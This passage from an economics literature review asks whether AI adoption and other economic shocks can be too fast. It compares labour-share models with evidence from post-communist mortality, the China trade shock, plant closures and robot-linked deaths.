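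Xupeng Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a similar idea as a process over time, and its model is the only one here with an explicit threshold. Firms replace workers with AI, wages fall as a share of national income, people buy less, profits come under pressure, and firms respond by replacing more workers. But AI also creates new work. If it does so faster than it destroys old work, labour's share of income holds up or rises. If displacement is somewhat faster, labour's share falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI's capabilities grow faster than a critical rate, labour's share drops to zero within a limited time unless the government steps in. The critical rate is higher when new work appears faster. Chen worries most about well-paid office workers whom AI can replace, because the best-paid fifth of Americans account for between 47% and 65% of consumer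 spending and hold many of the mortgages.

Chen offers this as a stress test, not a forecast, but the proof as printed does not support the threshold. In the proof, a small disturbance to labour's share dies out if a certain sum is positive. A stronger displacement response raises that sum and faster creation of new work lowers it, so the formula implies that displacement makes the economy more stable and new work makes it less stable, which is the reverse of Chen's conclusion. The explosive outcome is also hard to reconcile with Chen's estimate that AI will end up doing only about half of all tasks, since people would still earn wages for doing the rest. A spiral of falling demand is a reasonable worry, but this model does not establish a critical speed for it.

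### What each model means by too fast

| Model | What is too fast, or too much | Why it does harm | What would make a faster pace safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Adoption | Arrivals outpace retraining, and people give up for good | Better retraining, more new kinds of work |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Adoption, but not invention | Wages fall before workers can leave | Quicker moves to other jobs, payments to those who lose |
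| Beraja and Zorzi | Adoption | Workers cannot borrow while they look for work | Credit, large enough transfers |
| Adão and colleagues | Nothing; adjustment is too slow | Older workers lack the new skills | Skills that carry over between jobs |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | The amount of automation | Each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose | New income for displaced workers |
| Chen | Growth in AI's capabilities | Falling demand leads to more automation | Faster creation of new work, redistribution |

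None of these papers derives a maximum pace that would hold for every society. The best speed in the first three models depends on policy, and in Levy Yeyati's two papers it also depends on retraining and age. Only Chen's work supports slowing the development of AI as opposed to its use, and Chen's threshold is the least secure result in the group.

The reasons for slowing adoption are hard to add up. Lehr and Restrepo call crowded retraining an important argument for going slowly but leave it out of their calculations, so the taxes they calculate may be too low. Levy Yeyati leaves out savings and borrowing. But much of the case for slowing down would disappear if a government improved retraining and gave displaced workers access to credit, although these policies would cost less than forgoing output for a decade only if they worked.

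Levy Yeyati, Beraja and Zorzi, and Lehr and Restrepo all also assume that displaced workers can move into other occupations. Office and factory workers who lost routine jobs could move to work that machines could not do. If AI learns to do that work while people are still retraining for it, slower adoption still gives workers more years of pay, but it no longer helps them reach a safe occupation.

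Levy Yeyati proposes a way to test his model. If it is right, labour force participation should fall earlier and more steeply in countries that adopt AI quickly and have many routine jobs, especially among older and less educated workers. It should fall less in countries that expanded retraining beforehand. The test has to compare the whole path of the decline across countries, because two countries could end up with the same participation rate after very different transitions.

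## The end of communism: comparing countries and towns

Levy Yeyati's test requires countries that went through much the same change at different speeds. The closest case is the move from central planning to markets in more than two dozen countries after communist governments fell across central and eastern Europe in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Some privatized most of their large state firms within about two years, while others took a decade or more. Adult deaths rose steeply in some of these countries and hardly at all in others, and researchers have argued since 2009 about whether speed explains the difference.

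### Who died, and when

*Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2021) reviews three decades of research on Russia, the country at the centre of the argument. Men's life expectancy at birth fell from 63.4 years in 1991 to 57.4 in 1994, and women's from 74.2 to 71.1. For comparison, demographers projected that covid-19 would cut American life expectancy by 1.13 years in 2020.

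Mortality crises usually hit infants and old people hardest. In Russia the increase was largest among people of working age, as the change in death rates between 1989 and 1994 shows:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5% | +4% |
| 20–24 | +58% | +43% |
| 30–34 | +92% | +74% |
| 40–44 | +116% | +85% |
| 50–54 | +92% | +71% |
| 60–64 | +55% | +40% |
| 70–74 | +22% | +17% |

Most of the additional deaths were from heart attacks, strokes, accidents, injuries, homicide and suicide. In 1994, suicide killed 140 of every 100,000 Russian men in their early fifties. The rate among white American men aged 45 to 54 was 39 in 2015, when it was already causing alarm. Russians with little education died at much higher rates than graduates.

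Life expectancy began to recover in 1995, fell again after Russia's financial crisis of 1998, and started a long rise only in 2006. By 2019 it was 68.2 years for men and 78.2 for women, the highest in the country's history.

Other former Soviet republics had similar swings. Premature death rates among men rose by 68% in Russia and 63% in Latvia between 1990 and 1994, according to figures in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Central Europe recovered quickly, but much of the former Soviet Union did not regain its 1989 life expectancy until 2013, according to *The mortality crisis in transition economies*, a summary by the economist Giovanni Andrea Cornia for IZA World of Labor. He estimates that there were ten million excess deaths across the former communist countries of Europe between 1990 and 2000. Cornia (2019), in *A theory of why potentially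 favourable political and economic changes may lead...*, raises the total to 17 million by 2014. All these figures depend on a baseline, as with the suicides in Vienna, and the choice matters a great deal in Russia because deaths there had been unusually low in the years just before the crisis.

### The dispute over mass privatisation

Governments that wanted to quickly sell thousands of state firms had few buyers because their citizens had little money. Many gave the shares away instead, as vouchers to the whole population or directly to each firm's managers and workers. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, by Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), tested whether this policy could explain why deaths rose so much more in some countries than in others. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it gave away at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years.

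They then compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. After adjusting for the freeing of prices and trade, changes in income, starting conditions and other differences, they linked mass privatisation to a short-term rise of 12.8% in male death rates. The data were reasonably compatible with a rise of between 7.9% and 17.7% (the 95% confidence interval). With an alternative index of privatisation, the estimated rise was 7.8%. They suggested that mass privatisation raised death rates by increasing unemployment, since it was also associated with a 56% rise in male unemployment.

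They also found something like a measure of absorptive capacity in the share of people who belonged to a social organisation. The link between privatisation and death weakened by a steady amount with each additional percentage point of membership. Where membership exceeded 45% of the population, the estimated rise in deaths was 3.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. The 45% figure is about where the link became too weak to detect, not a threshold at which its strength changed abruptly.

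A press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, *Countries undergoing economic change urged to limit social and health costs* (2009), presented the result as a contrast between fast and gradual reformers. Male deaths rose by 42% in the five worst-hit countries (Russia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia) and fell by 10% in the five that did best (Albania, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia). That gap is about four times the 12.8% that remained after the adjustments, so even on the study's own estimate, most of the gap had other causes. The Czech Republic also fits badly among the gradual reformers, because its government started handing out vouchers for large state firms in 1992.

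Two groups of economists soon reworked the data. *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), a letter to the *Lancet* by John Earle and Scott Gehlbach, concentrated on the former Soviet Union, because the original study had found no link in central and eastern Europe. Earle and Gehlbach made three changes:

- They recoded the variable for mass privatisation, because its values did not match the published definition.
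- They allowed one or two years for the policy to affect deaths.
- They allowed each country to have its own long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it. With a two-year lag and country trends, privatisation appeared to lower mortality. Earle and Gehlbach did not believe it had. They argued that the data could support either conclusion, depending on choices nobody could settle in advance.

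Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, reached a similar verdict from the same data. Their best argument is that Russia's programme came too late to explain any deaths in 1992 or many in 1993, yet the crisis was already at its peak by 1994. In a letter reported by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, Gerry's team noted that Russia announced the programme in December 1992 and completed it in June 1994.

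Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied in the *Lancet* that both groups had made biologically implausible assumptions and serious methodological errors. They called the re-analyses "data torture" and complained that critics on both teams had taken money from organisations that supported privatisation and had not declared a conflict of interest. Stuckler told RFE/RL that the critics had altered the study so much that they were no longer testing its hypothesis. He also said journalists had been wrong to report privatisation as a direct cause of the deaths. Earle called this disingenuous, because the original article had described mass privatisation as "a crucial determinant" of the differences between countries.

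The critics have the stronger case overall, though not on every point. A lag of a year or two makes sense if men first lose their jobs and then their health, but suicides and fatal drinking bouts can follow a shock within weeks. Giving each country its own trend can also hide a real effect, because over only 14 years a lasting rise in deaths looks much like a trend. Recoding a variable to match its published definition is harder to object to. The finding is weak evidence because any two of these three reasonable changes can erase it, regardless of who funded the critics.

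The evidence for the unemployment path is weaker. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle described data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism, some followed for 20 years. Firms that passed to domestic owners cut few or no jobs compared with similar firms still in state hands, and firms that passed to foreign owners generally grew by 10% to 30%. In Russia, privatised firms produced less, but their productivity fell even further, so they employed slightly more people. This comparison would miss harm that privatisation did to the whole economy at once, since the state firms would have suffered too. Earle and Gehlbach (2011), in *Did Post-communist Privatization Increase Mortality?*, also compared regions within Russia and found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths there.

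Even if the 12.8% figure were right, it would not isolate the effect of speed, because mass privatisation meant not only moving quickly but also giving away a large share of industry, often to insiders. A country that sold the same firms just as quickly to experienced owners would not count as a mass privatiser.

### Twenty company towns

Stuckler, King and McKee later joined a larger project, PrivMort, which compared towns within one country and so avoided many of the problems of comparing Russia with Slovenia. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) reports the project's main result. The scholars chose Russian towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people that were dominated by one enterprise. That enterprise had to employ more than 7.5% of the town's population, counting children and pensioners, and be at least three times the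 size of the next largest. Such enterprises often ran the town's housing, clinics, nurseries and holiday homes as well as its factory.

Azarova and colleagues classified a town as fast if its main enterprise transferred at least 90% of its shares in any two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998, and as slow if it transferred less than 50%. They left out the towns in between to sharpen the contrast, so their result can show whether fast and slow towns differed in deaths, but not whether deaths rose evenly with speed or jumped at some point between 50% and 90%. They planned a separate study of more towns to examine this.

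To make the groups comparable, the researchers used eight features to estimate how likely each town had been to privatise fast, then paired ten fast towns with the ten slow towns that had the closest scores. The study protocol, *Mortality in Transition* (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016), lists the features: population, death rate, deaths from alcohol poisoning, the ratio of dependants to workers, average wage, doctors per head, living space and air pollution. The wage figures are from 1992 and the rest are from 1991.

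No existing records linked deaths to people's jobs and habits, so the team collected this information through interviews. Between November 2014 and March 2015, interviewers called at every fourth household along random routes and asked respondents about their parents, two eldest siblings and first husband or long-term partner. They asked about first husbands because asking only about current ones would have missed men who died young. They completed 13,932 usable interviews. The analysis of men covers 12,086 who were aged 20 to 69 in 1992, of whom 1,190 died by the end of 1998.

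The death rate among these men was 15% higher in the fast towns after adjusting only for age, and 17% higher after also adjusting for education and occupation. Adding drinking, smoking, marital status and poverty brought the difference to 13%, a rate ratio of 1.13 with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.26. The ratio for women was similar, at 1.18, but only 406 women died, and the confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.43 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

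Two checks support the result. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before any privatisation. They also did not differ in the 1990s among relatives who had spent much of the decade living elsewhere. The cause of the later difference between the towns therefore began around the time of the reforms and affected the people who lived there.

The interval of 1.01 to 1.26 is probably too narrow, however, because it was calculated as if the men were independent. Men in the same town shared an employer, a hospital and a supply of vodka, and there were only 20 towns. When Azarova and colleagues allowed for differences between individual towns in the model that included education and occupation, the interval around 1.17 widened from 1.05–1.31 to 1.01–1.36. The same proportional widening around 1.13 would give roughly 0.97 to 1.31. An effect is still more likely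 than not, but the smallest of the estimates could be due to chance.

The effect is also small compared with the overall rise in deaths. A ratio of 1.13 implies that about 61 of the 534 deaths among 5,018 men in the fast towns would not have happened at the slower pace. Across Russia, death rates for men in their thirties, forties and fifties rose by 61% to 116%. Even if fast privatisation had raised death rates by 13% in every Russian town, it would explain only a minor part of that increase.

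From 1999 to 2006, the death rate among men was still 18% higher in the fast towns than in the slow ones, after adjustment for education and occupation. The slow towns had not caught up, which is what one would expect if slower change reduces total harm and doesn't just spread it over more years. But towns were classed as slow regardless of how much of the enterprise the state eventually sold, so some may have gone through a smaller change as well as a slower one.

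*Privatisation and mortality in Russia* (Vlassov and Vishnevsky, 2017), a commentary published with the study, suggests another difference between the towns. Some enterprises privatised slowly because the state at first banned their privatisation. Their towns kept their privileges for longer, including centrally supplied goods, which could have kept people alive regardless of privatisation. Young, healthy families may also have left the fast towns, which would raise the death rate among those who remained. Azarova and colleagues acknowledge that migration is a problem but note that it could affect the results in either direction, because families that had lost a father may have left too. They also argue that politics, rather than the towns' economic or social condition, decided which towns privatised fast. That is a fair answer to the charge that sicker towns privatised first, but it doesn't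 rule out an effect from the special supplies.

The study's figures give little support to unemployment as the cause, since 13% of men in both groups of towns were not working in the 1990s. A better candidate is the loss of the clinics, housing and other benefits that enterprises had provided. Privatised firms dropped these benefits, and town councils could not afford to replace them. If that loss killed people, the fast towns suffered because protection disappeared before anyone had rebuilt it, much as in Ogburn's account of industrial accidents. In that case, a government could have prevented the harm either by funding the clinics or by delaying the sale.

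### Vodka and postponed deaths

Alcohol is the main alternative to privatisation as an explanation. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking that cut the production and sale of alcohol and raised its price. Male deaths fell sharply. The campaign ended in 1988, and most controls on alcohol ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. The price of vodka, adjusted for inflation, fell by 77% between 1990 and 1994, and consumption soared.

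Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, argue that this sequence explains a substantial share of the crisis. Suppose drinking normally kills 100 people a year in a region, and the campaign cuts this to 70 for three years. Most of the 90 people it saves are still heavy drinkers. If all 90 die in the three years after the campaign ends, deaths rise to 130 a year. That is 86% more than during the campaign, but the total over the six years is the same as it would have been without the campaign.

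If this is right, deaths in the 1990s should have risen most where the campaign had worked best. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* finds this pattern in yearly data on Russia's regions from 1970 to 2000, assembled from archives. Brainerd knows of no other study in economics that uses a natural experiment to identify a cause of the Russian crisis. The explanation also accounts for where the crisis occurred, since the campaign covered the whole Soviet Union but not Poland or Czechoslovakia.

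Plenty of direct evidence shows that drinking killed Russian men. Researchers who examined 25,000 autopsies in Siberia found lethal or near-lethal levels of alcohol in 21% of the men recorded as dying of heart disease. The same group used a study of 48,000 deaths in three Siberian cities to estimate that alcohol may have caused more than half of all deaths among adult Russian men between 1990 and 2001.

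Postponed deaths cannot explain the whole rise in mortality, because they should run out after a few years. Russian men's life expectancy fell by two years between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis and a decade after the campaign had ended, and was still only about 59 in 2005. *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*, a study of Czech and Polish mortality, notes that Russian deaths rose above their level before the campaign, which postponed deaths alone would not produce. Something else was making people drink more, making them sicker, or both.

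Cornia attributes the mortality crisis to acute stress. He points out that it mainly hit people who were unemployed, single, poorly educated or newly arrived in a city. In the 2019 paper, he argues that even desirable reforms can kill when they are abrupt, unexpected and uncontrolled and when institutions are too weak to soften their effects. China and Vietnam reformed gradually and had no comparable crisis. This fits his argument, but both countries also kept their governments and borders, while Russia lost an empire and its whole political system. Cornia concedes that data on alcohol and stress in these years are too patchy to establish how much each contributed.

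Stress and alcohol are also hard to separate in principle, because stressed people drink. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how cheap alcohol became available almost overnight, at the same time as job losses, hyperinflation, unpaid wages and a temporary breakdown of law and order. Brainerd reports a broad consensus that alcohol and stress were the most important causes. Researchers have largely ruled out worse medical care, pollution and poor nutrition as main causes. But she thinks they have made only limited progress in finding what led to the drinking and stress, since most studies compare whole countries or regions where many things changed at once.

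PrivMort's data provide little evidence that fast privatisation killed people by driving them to drink. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) examined men's consumption of homemade spirits, unregistered alcohol and substitutes such as aftershave. In company towns, men in fast-privatised places drank no more of these than men in slow ones. In towns with several industries, the odds that a man regularly drank homemade alcohol were 3.3 times as high in fast places as in slow ones, which led Gugushvili and colleagues to conclude that speed was associated with dangerous drinking. But the protocol by Irdam and colleagues lists only one slow town of that kind in Russia, so the difference may reflect little more than the habits of that town.

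If alcohol explains the deaths, speed mattered less than Stuckler and colleagues argue. Vodka at a quarter of its old price would have killed many people even if the price had taken ten years to fall, though a slower fall would have given the government time to notice and raise the tax on vodka. Russian death rates later fell about as fast as they had risen. Between 2005 and 2010 they fell by 40% for men in their early forties and by 51% for men in their early twenties. Russia tightened its alcohol laws during this period, and Brainerd thinks the laws helped. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* is more doubtful, because alcohol-related deaths had started to fall before the main measures took effect.

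### Poland and East Germany

Poland freed most prices and opened its economy to foreign trade at the start of 1990, in one of the most abrupt reforms anywhere. Around that time, life expectancy fell by almost a year for men and about four months for women. Life expectancy then recovered, and deaths declined fairly steadily through the 1990s and 2000s. Poland's experience suggests that fast reform alone is not enough to cause a mortality crisis.

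But Poland moved slowly on the one reform that Stuckler and colleagues blame, selling its large state firms over many years. Poland is therefore evidence against a general limit on the speed of economic reform, but it fits the narrower claim about mass privatisation. It fits the alcohol explanation equally well, because Poland did not go through Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign or its aftermath.

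East Germany is a harder test of both the general and the narrow claim, because few societies have changed so much so quickly in peacetime. In 1990 it took on West Germany's currency, laws and political system within months. A state agency, the Treuhand, had sold or closed nearly all of its firms by the end of 1994. About three-quarters of workers left their 1989 employer, and more than 40% were unemployed at some point before 1996.

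Deaths did rise briefly. Riphahn and Zimmermann (1997) found that between 1989 and 1991 death rates among East German men rose by up to 30% in some age groups. Men's life expectancy fell by almost a year, about as much as in Poland, while women's hardly changed. Part of the rise may come from changes in record-keeping or from healthy people moving west. *Regional Mortality Disparities in Germany* attributes the rise largely to young men dying in traffic. Such deaths are a direct danger of suddenly having more and faster cars, so they are weak evidence about the strain of adapting to a new society.

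Men's life expectancy then rose by 2.4 years between 1991/92 and 1996/97. In 1989, East Germans could expect to live about two and a half years less than West Germans. By 2013 the gap was 1.2 years for men and 0.1 for women, according to *The German East-West Mortality Difference*. If one fixed limit on the pace of change applied to all societies, it would have to be higher than the pace in East Germany, and therefore far higher than the pace in most of Russia.

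The obvious difference is that West German taxpayers paid for East Germans' pensions, unemployment benefits and new hospitals on a scale that no other post-communist country could match. The pattern of recovery suggests that some of this money saved lives. *The importance of regional availability of health care for old age survival* found that deaths fell sooner in East German towns with university hospitals, where modern treatment arrived first, than in the rest of the region. Older men in those towns reached the West German death rate for heart and circulatory disease by the early 2000s. Beraja and Zorzi's model also predicts less damage where displaced workers have money to live on.

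Some of the improvement after reunification would probably have happened anyway, because deaths from cardiovascular disease in East Germany had already fallen by 16% between 1980 and 1990 (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2018). Unusually, East Germans who disliked the new conditions could also move to the West without needing a visa or a new language. A country that changed as quickly but had no rich neighbour should not expect the same result.

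Death rates also leave out much of what happened to East German families. The fertility rate fell from about 1.5 children per woman in 1990 to 0.75 in 1994. Marriages fell from 7.9 per 1,000 people in 1989 to 3.1 in 1993. Divorces dropped by more than three-quarters between 1989 and 1992, in part because West German law required couples to live apart first. People seem to have put off almost every lasting decision about family life. This is good evidence that they experienced a shock, but not that it harmed them, because a couple who wait for secure jobs before having a child may be adapting sensibly.

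People's ratings of their own lives are a more direct measure. In the mid-1990s, people in post-communist countries were much less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere, even after researchers adjusted for income. In Russia, reported happiness fell until the late 1990s. Brainerd reports that the happiness gap between post-communist countries and similar countries had closed by 2016, about 25 years after the change began.

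## Local job losses from imports, plant closures and robots

So much changed at once in the post-communist countries that researchers still disagree about why so many people died there. Job losses within one stable country are easier to interpret. When one American town loses jobs to Chinese imports, a plant closure or industrial robots and another does not, both still have the same currency and federal government, and much the same laws. Economists and health researchers have compared such places to measure how losing an industry affects employment, deaths and addiction.

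### How exposure designs work

Most of these studies use an exposure design. Researchers first record which industries employed people in each place before the shock. They then measure how hard the shock hit each industry across the whole country, and average these figures for each place, weighting every industry by its share of local jobs:

exposure of place c = Σⱼ (Lⱼc / Lc) · gⱼ

Here Lⱼc is the number of people in place c who work in industry j, Lc is the total number of workers there, and gⱼ is the size of the shock to industry j. In an invented example, g is 40 for furniture, 5 for aircraft parts and zero for services. A county with 20% of its workers in furniture and the rest in services has an exposure of 8, while a county with 20% in aircraft parts and the rest in services has an exposure of 1. If overdose deaths per 100,000 people then rise by 6 in the first county and by 4 in the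 second, 7 more points of exposure are associated with 2 more deaths per 100,000. Subtracting one county's rise from the other's removes the effect of a national recession that hit both equally.

As in other natural experiments, the places have to be comparable, so researchers check whether deaths in them followed parallel paths before the shock. They also need a shock that started outside the places it hit. American imports could have grown because of something happening in America, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, used China's sales to other rich countries to predict each American industry's imports from China. If Chinese furniture sold better in all those countries at once, the cause was probably in China.

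If a shock harms two counties, comparing them shows only the additional harm in the more exposed one. Harm can also spread between places, for instance when a furniture town stops buying timber from its neighbours. Ugolini and Verma (2025) developed a method to trace such links among 722 American labour markets.

### Places recovered, but workers did not

The best-studied case is the China shock, the fast rise of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s and its effects on manufacturing regions elsewhere. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese goods rose from 0.6% to 4.6% of American spending on goods, and the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. They also compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people travel to work. Between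 2000 and 2007, a zone more exposed to Chinese imports than three-quarters of the others lost an additional 4.5% of its manufacturing jobs compared with a zone more exposed than only a quarter. Its employment rate fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and its average weekly pay by 0.8% more.

Few people moved away, and many relied on benefits instead. Federal disability payments per head rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from the programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die. In Levy Yeyati's model, this kind of permanent exit from work is the lasting damage of a fast transition.

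Import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, which gave economists nearly a decade to study the aftermath. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that exposed zones still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per head in 2019. Over the whole period, the shock lowered the share of people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points. Cheaper goods offset some of the loss, but average real income still fell outright in a substantial share of zones, even on generous estimates of that benefit.

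*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked census data to employers' records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, because local averages can't show what happened to the people who lost their jobs. New jobs outside manufacturing had made up for about 60% of the lost factory jobs by 2010, and more than made up for all of them after that. But hardly any former factory workers moved into the new jobs. Most went to young adults and immigrants taking their first job in the United States, and women, graduates and members of ethnic minorities gained disproportionately. The jobs were mostly in low-paying services such as shops, restaurants, schools and local health care, partly serving older residents who no longer worked.

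The original factory workers never fully recovered their earnings, and those without a degree and those who already earned little did worst. Contrary to standard economic models, the shock also made people less likely to move into or out of exposed places, and this was still true in 2019. The working-age population therefore grew faster than employment, and the employment rate stayed low even though there were more jobs than before.

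This resembles the generational adjustment that Adão and colleagues found after 1980. A slower shock would have let more factory workers reach retirement before their jobs disappeared, though a delay of a few years would have spared only a small minority. Researchers cannot test this directly with the data because Chinese imports rose over much the same years throughout the country.

The same surge of Chinese exports reached other countries at about the same time, and regions that competed with Chinese factories also lost manufacturing jobs in Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Italy, Britain and Australia. Total losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, than in the United States and Britain, which did not. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, because their firms bought cheap Chinese parts and exported more.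 These differences reflect each country's gains from trade with China as well as its losses, so they are weak evidence of how fast a country can adjust to a given loss.

### Overdoses after trade shocks

*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2018) tested whether the same kind of shock raised deaths of despair, meaning deaths from drug overdose, alcohol-related disease and suicide. It used a change in American tariff law. Before 2000, Chinese goods faced low tariffs only because the president and Congress renewed the arrangement every year. If they had failed to renew it, most tariffs would have jumped to rates that Congress set in 1930. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, which removed the risk of a sudden increase and made it much safer for firms to move production to China.

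Pierce and Schott measured each industry's shock as the gap between the 1930 rate and the low rate, which averaged 30 percentage points. The 1930 rates could not reflect which industries were declining in 2000, because Congress had set them 70 years earlier. The researchers calculated exposure for about 3,100 counties and compared it with death certificates from 1990 to 2013. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile of counties was associated with 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. Exposure had no detectable link with overdose deaths before the law changed.

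The increase was confined to white people and appeared in most age groups between 20 and 54. Pierce and Schott found no clear effect on suicide or alcohol-related liver disease, and none on cancer or other internal illnesses. Unemployment and labour force participation were also 1 to 2 percentage points worse in the exposed counties, which fits the idea that job losses caused the deaths. The result held after they adjusted for expansions of public health insurance and for state opioid laws. When they compared counties only with others in the same state and year, the estimate became much less precise, though deaths still appeared to rise.

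Disability insurance may be one path from job loss to addiction. Displaced workers who apply for it have to see doctors, and from the late 1990s many American doctors treated pain with strong opioids. Disability payments rose in the exposed counties, but Pierce and Schott had no records of individual prescriptions, so this explanation of the deaths remains a guess.

*Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) applied a similar design to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which opened American industries to Mexican competition in 1994. In areas with average exposure, the agreement raised annual death rates by 0.68% over the next 15 years (standard error 0.19, or a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.05%). Deaths rose in all broad age groups and in both sexes, but especially among working-age men, who also lost a disproportionate number of jobs.

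They then looked at other local shocks and found that deaths rose when an area's manufacturing employment fell but went down when other employment fell. This is a serious problem for inferring a general speed limit from factory towns, because two areas could lose the same number of jobs over the same number of years and see deaths move in opposite directions. It also makes deaths in factory towns a poor forecast of what would happen if AI mainly removed office jobs.

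### When the car plant closes

A plant closure is more sudden than a rise in imports. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) examined car plants because communities often had little notice of a closure, and companies usually completed it within one or two years of the announcement. The study covered 112 counties that relied heavily on manufacturing and lay within commuting range of a car assembly plant. A nearby plant closed between 2002 and 2009 in 29 of these counties, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open until at least 2016.

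Before the closures, opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards they rose faster where plants had closed, with the gap growing in each of the first five years and then levelling off:

| Adults | Extra opioid deaths a year per 100,000, five years after closure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All aged 18–65 | 8.6 | 2.6 to 14.6 |
| White men aged 18–34 | 20.1 | 8.8 to 31.3 |
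| White men aged 35–65 | 12.8 | 5.7 to 20.0 |
| White women aged 18–34 | 6.4 | 0.4 to 12.3 |

At the same point, counties whose plants had stayed open had about 12 opioid deaths per 100,000. The effect is large, but the intervals are wide because the 29 counties belonged to only ten commuting zones. Estimates for older white women and for other ethnic groups were generally smaller and less certain. A nearby closure made much less difference in counties with little manufacturing, which supports the view that the loss of factory work explains the effect.

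The five-year build-up suggests that most of these people did not die from the immediate shock of a closure. Addiction usually takes time to become fatal, and the drugs were also changing. Deaths from heroin and other illicit opioids rose by 5.8 per 100,000 (1.7 to 9.8). Deaths from prescription opioids rose by an estimated 4.4 per 100,000, but the interval included zero. Younger white adults accounted for more of the illicit opioid deaths, and older white men for more of the prescription opioid deaths. Venkataramani and colleagues adjusted for nationwide changes in drug supply, but not for illicit opioids reaching some regions before others. If these drugs arrived earlier in the towns that had lost plants, the estimate is too high.

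Overdose deaths are also an imperfect measure of addiction, because they rise when users switch to a deadlier drug, even if the number of people addicted does not. Death certificates did not list the person's occupation, so the researchers could not tell whether the dead had worked at the plant, lived with someone who had, or had no connection with it.

### Robots and middle-aged deaths

Industrial robots spread more gradually. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American areas that gained more and fewer robots between 1993 and 2007, using differences in adoption that were not caused by local economic conditions. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one more robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men and 4 more per 100,000 women aged 45 to 54. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease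 all contributed. The evidence for the overall increase in this age group is stronger than the evidence for any one cause, because the causes varied by age and sex.

The increase in deaths is large compared with the number of jobs lost. *You have been terminated*, an article on taxing robots, reports Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 180 to 340 jobs per 100,000 people. If middle-aged men lost jobs at that average rate, there was one extra death a year for every 23 to 43 who lost work. Few researchers would expect job loss alone to be that deadly. Either these men lost jobs at a much higher rate than average, or the harm reached people who kept their jobs, or the estimate of extra deaths is too high.

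Workplace injuries are easier to rule out as the link between robots and addiction. Workers hurt by machines often get painkillers, but Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, found that a typical difference in robot exposure (one standard deviation) went with about 16% fewer injuries at work. They also found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in American counties with more robots, so the deaths rose even though work had become physically safer.

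O'Brien and colleagues also found that automation did less to raise suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Center for Retirement Research's *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths* notes that states with generous Medicaid programmes spent some of their Medicaid money on treating addiction. This is some of the best evidence in this literature for absorptive capacity, because it compares places with the same amount of automation but different levels of protection. But generous states differ from others in many ways, including their drug laws, so protection may not be the only reason automation did less harm there.

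### Despair or drug supply

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the phrase "deaths of despair," reject the common reading that recent economic hardship drove Americans to drugs. In *Deaths of despair redux* (2018), they point out that these deaths kept rising through the 2008 recession without following changes in income, and that European countries had very different recessions with no matching differences in mortality. They blame a broad decline in the lives of Americans without a degree who became adults after 1970. These people had worse jobs, weaker unions and less stable marriages than their parents, and their religious life changed too. Case and Deaton argue that opioids then made this decline worse.

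If they are right, the most famous account of deaths from economic change describes a slow decline, in which each generation entered adulthood with somewhat poorer prospects than the last and the deaths came decades later. That would be evidence against the idea that people can absorb any change as long as it is gradual, but it would not show that a faster decline would have done less harm.

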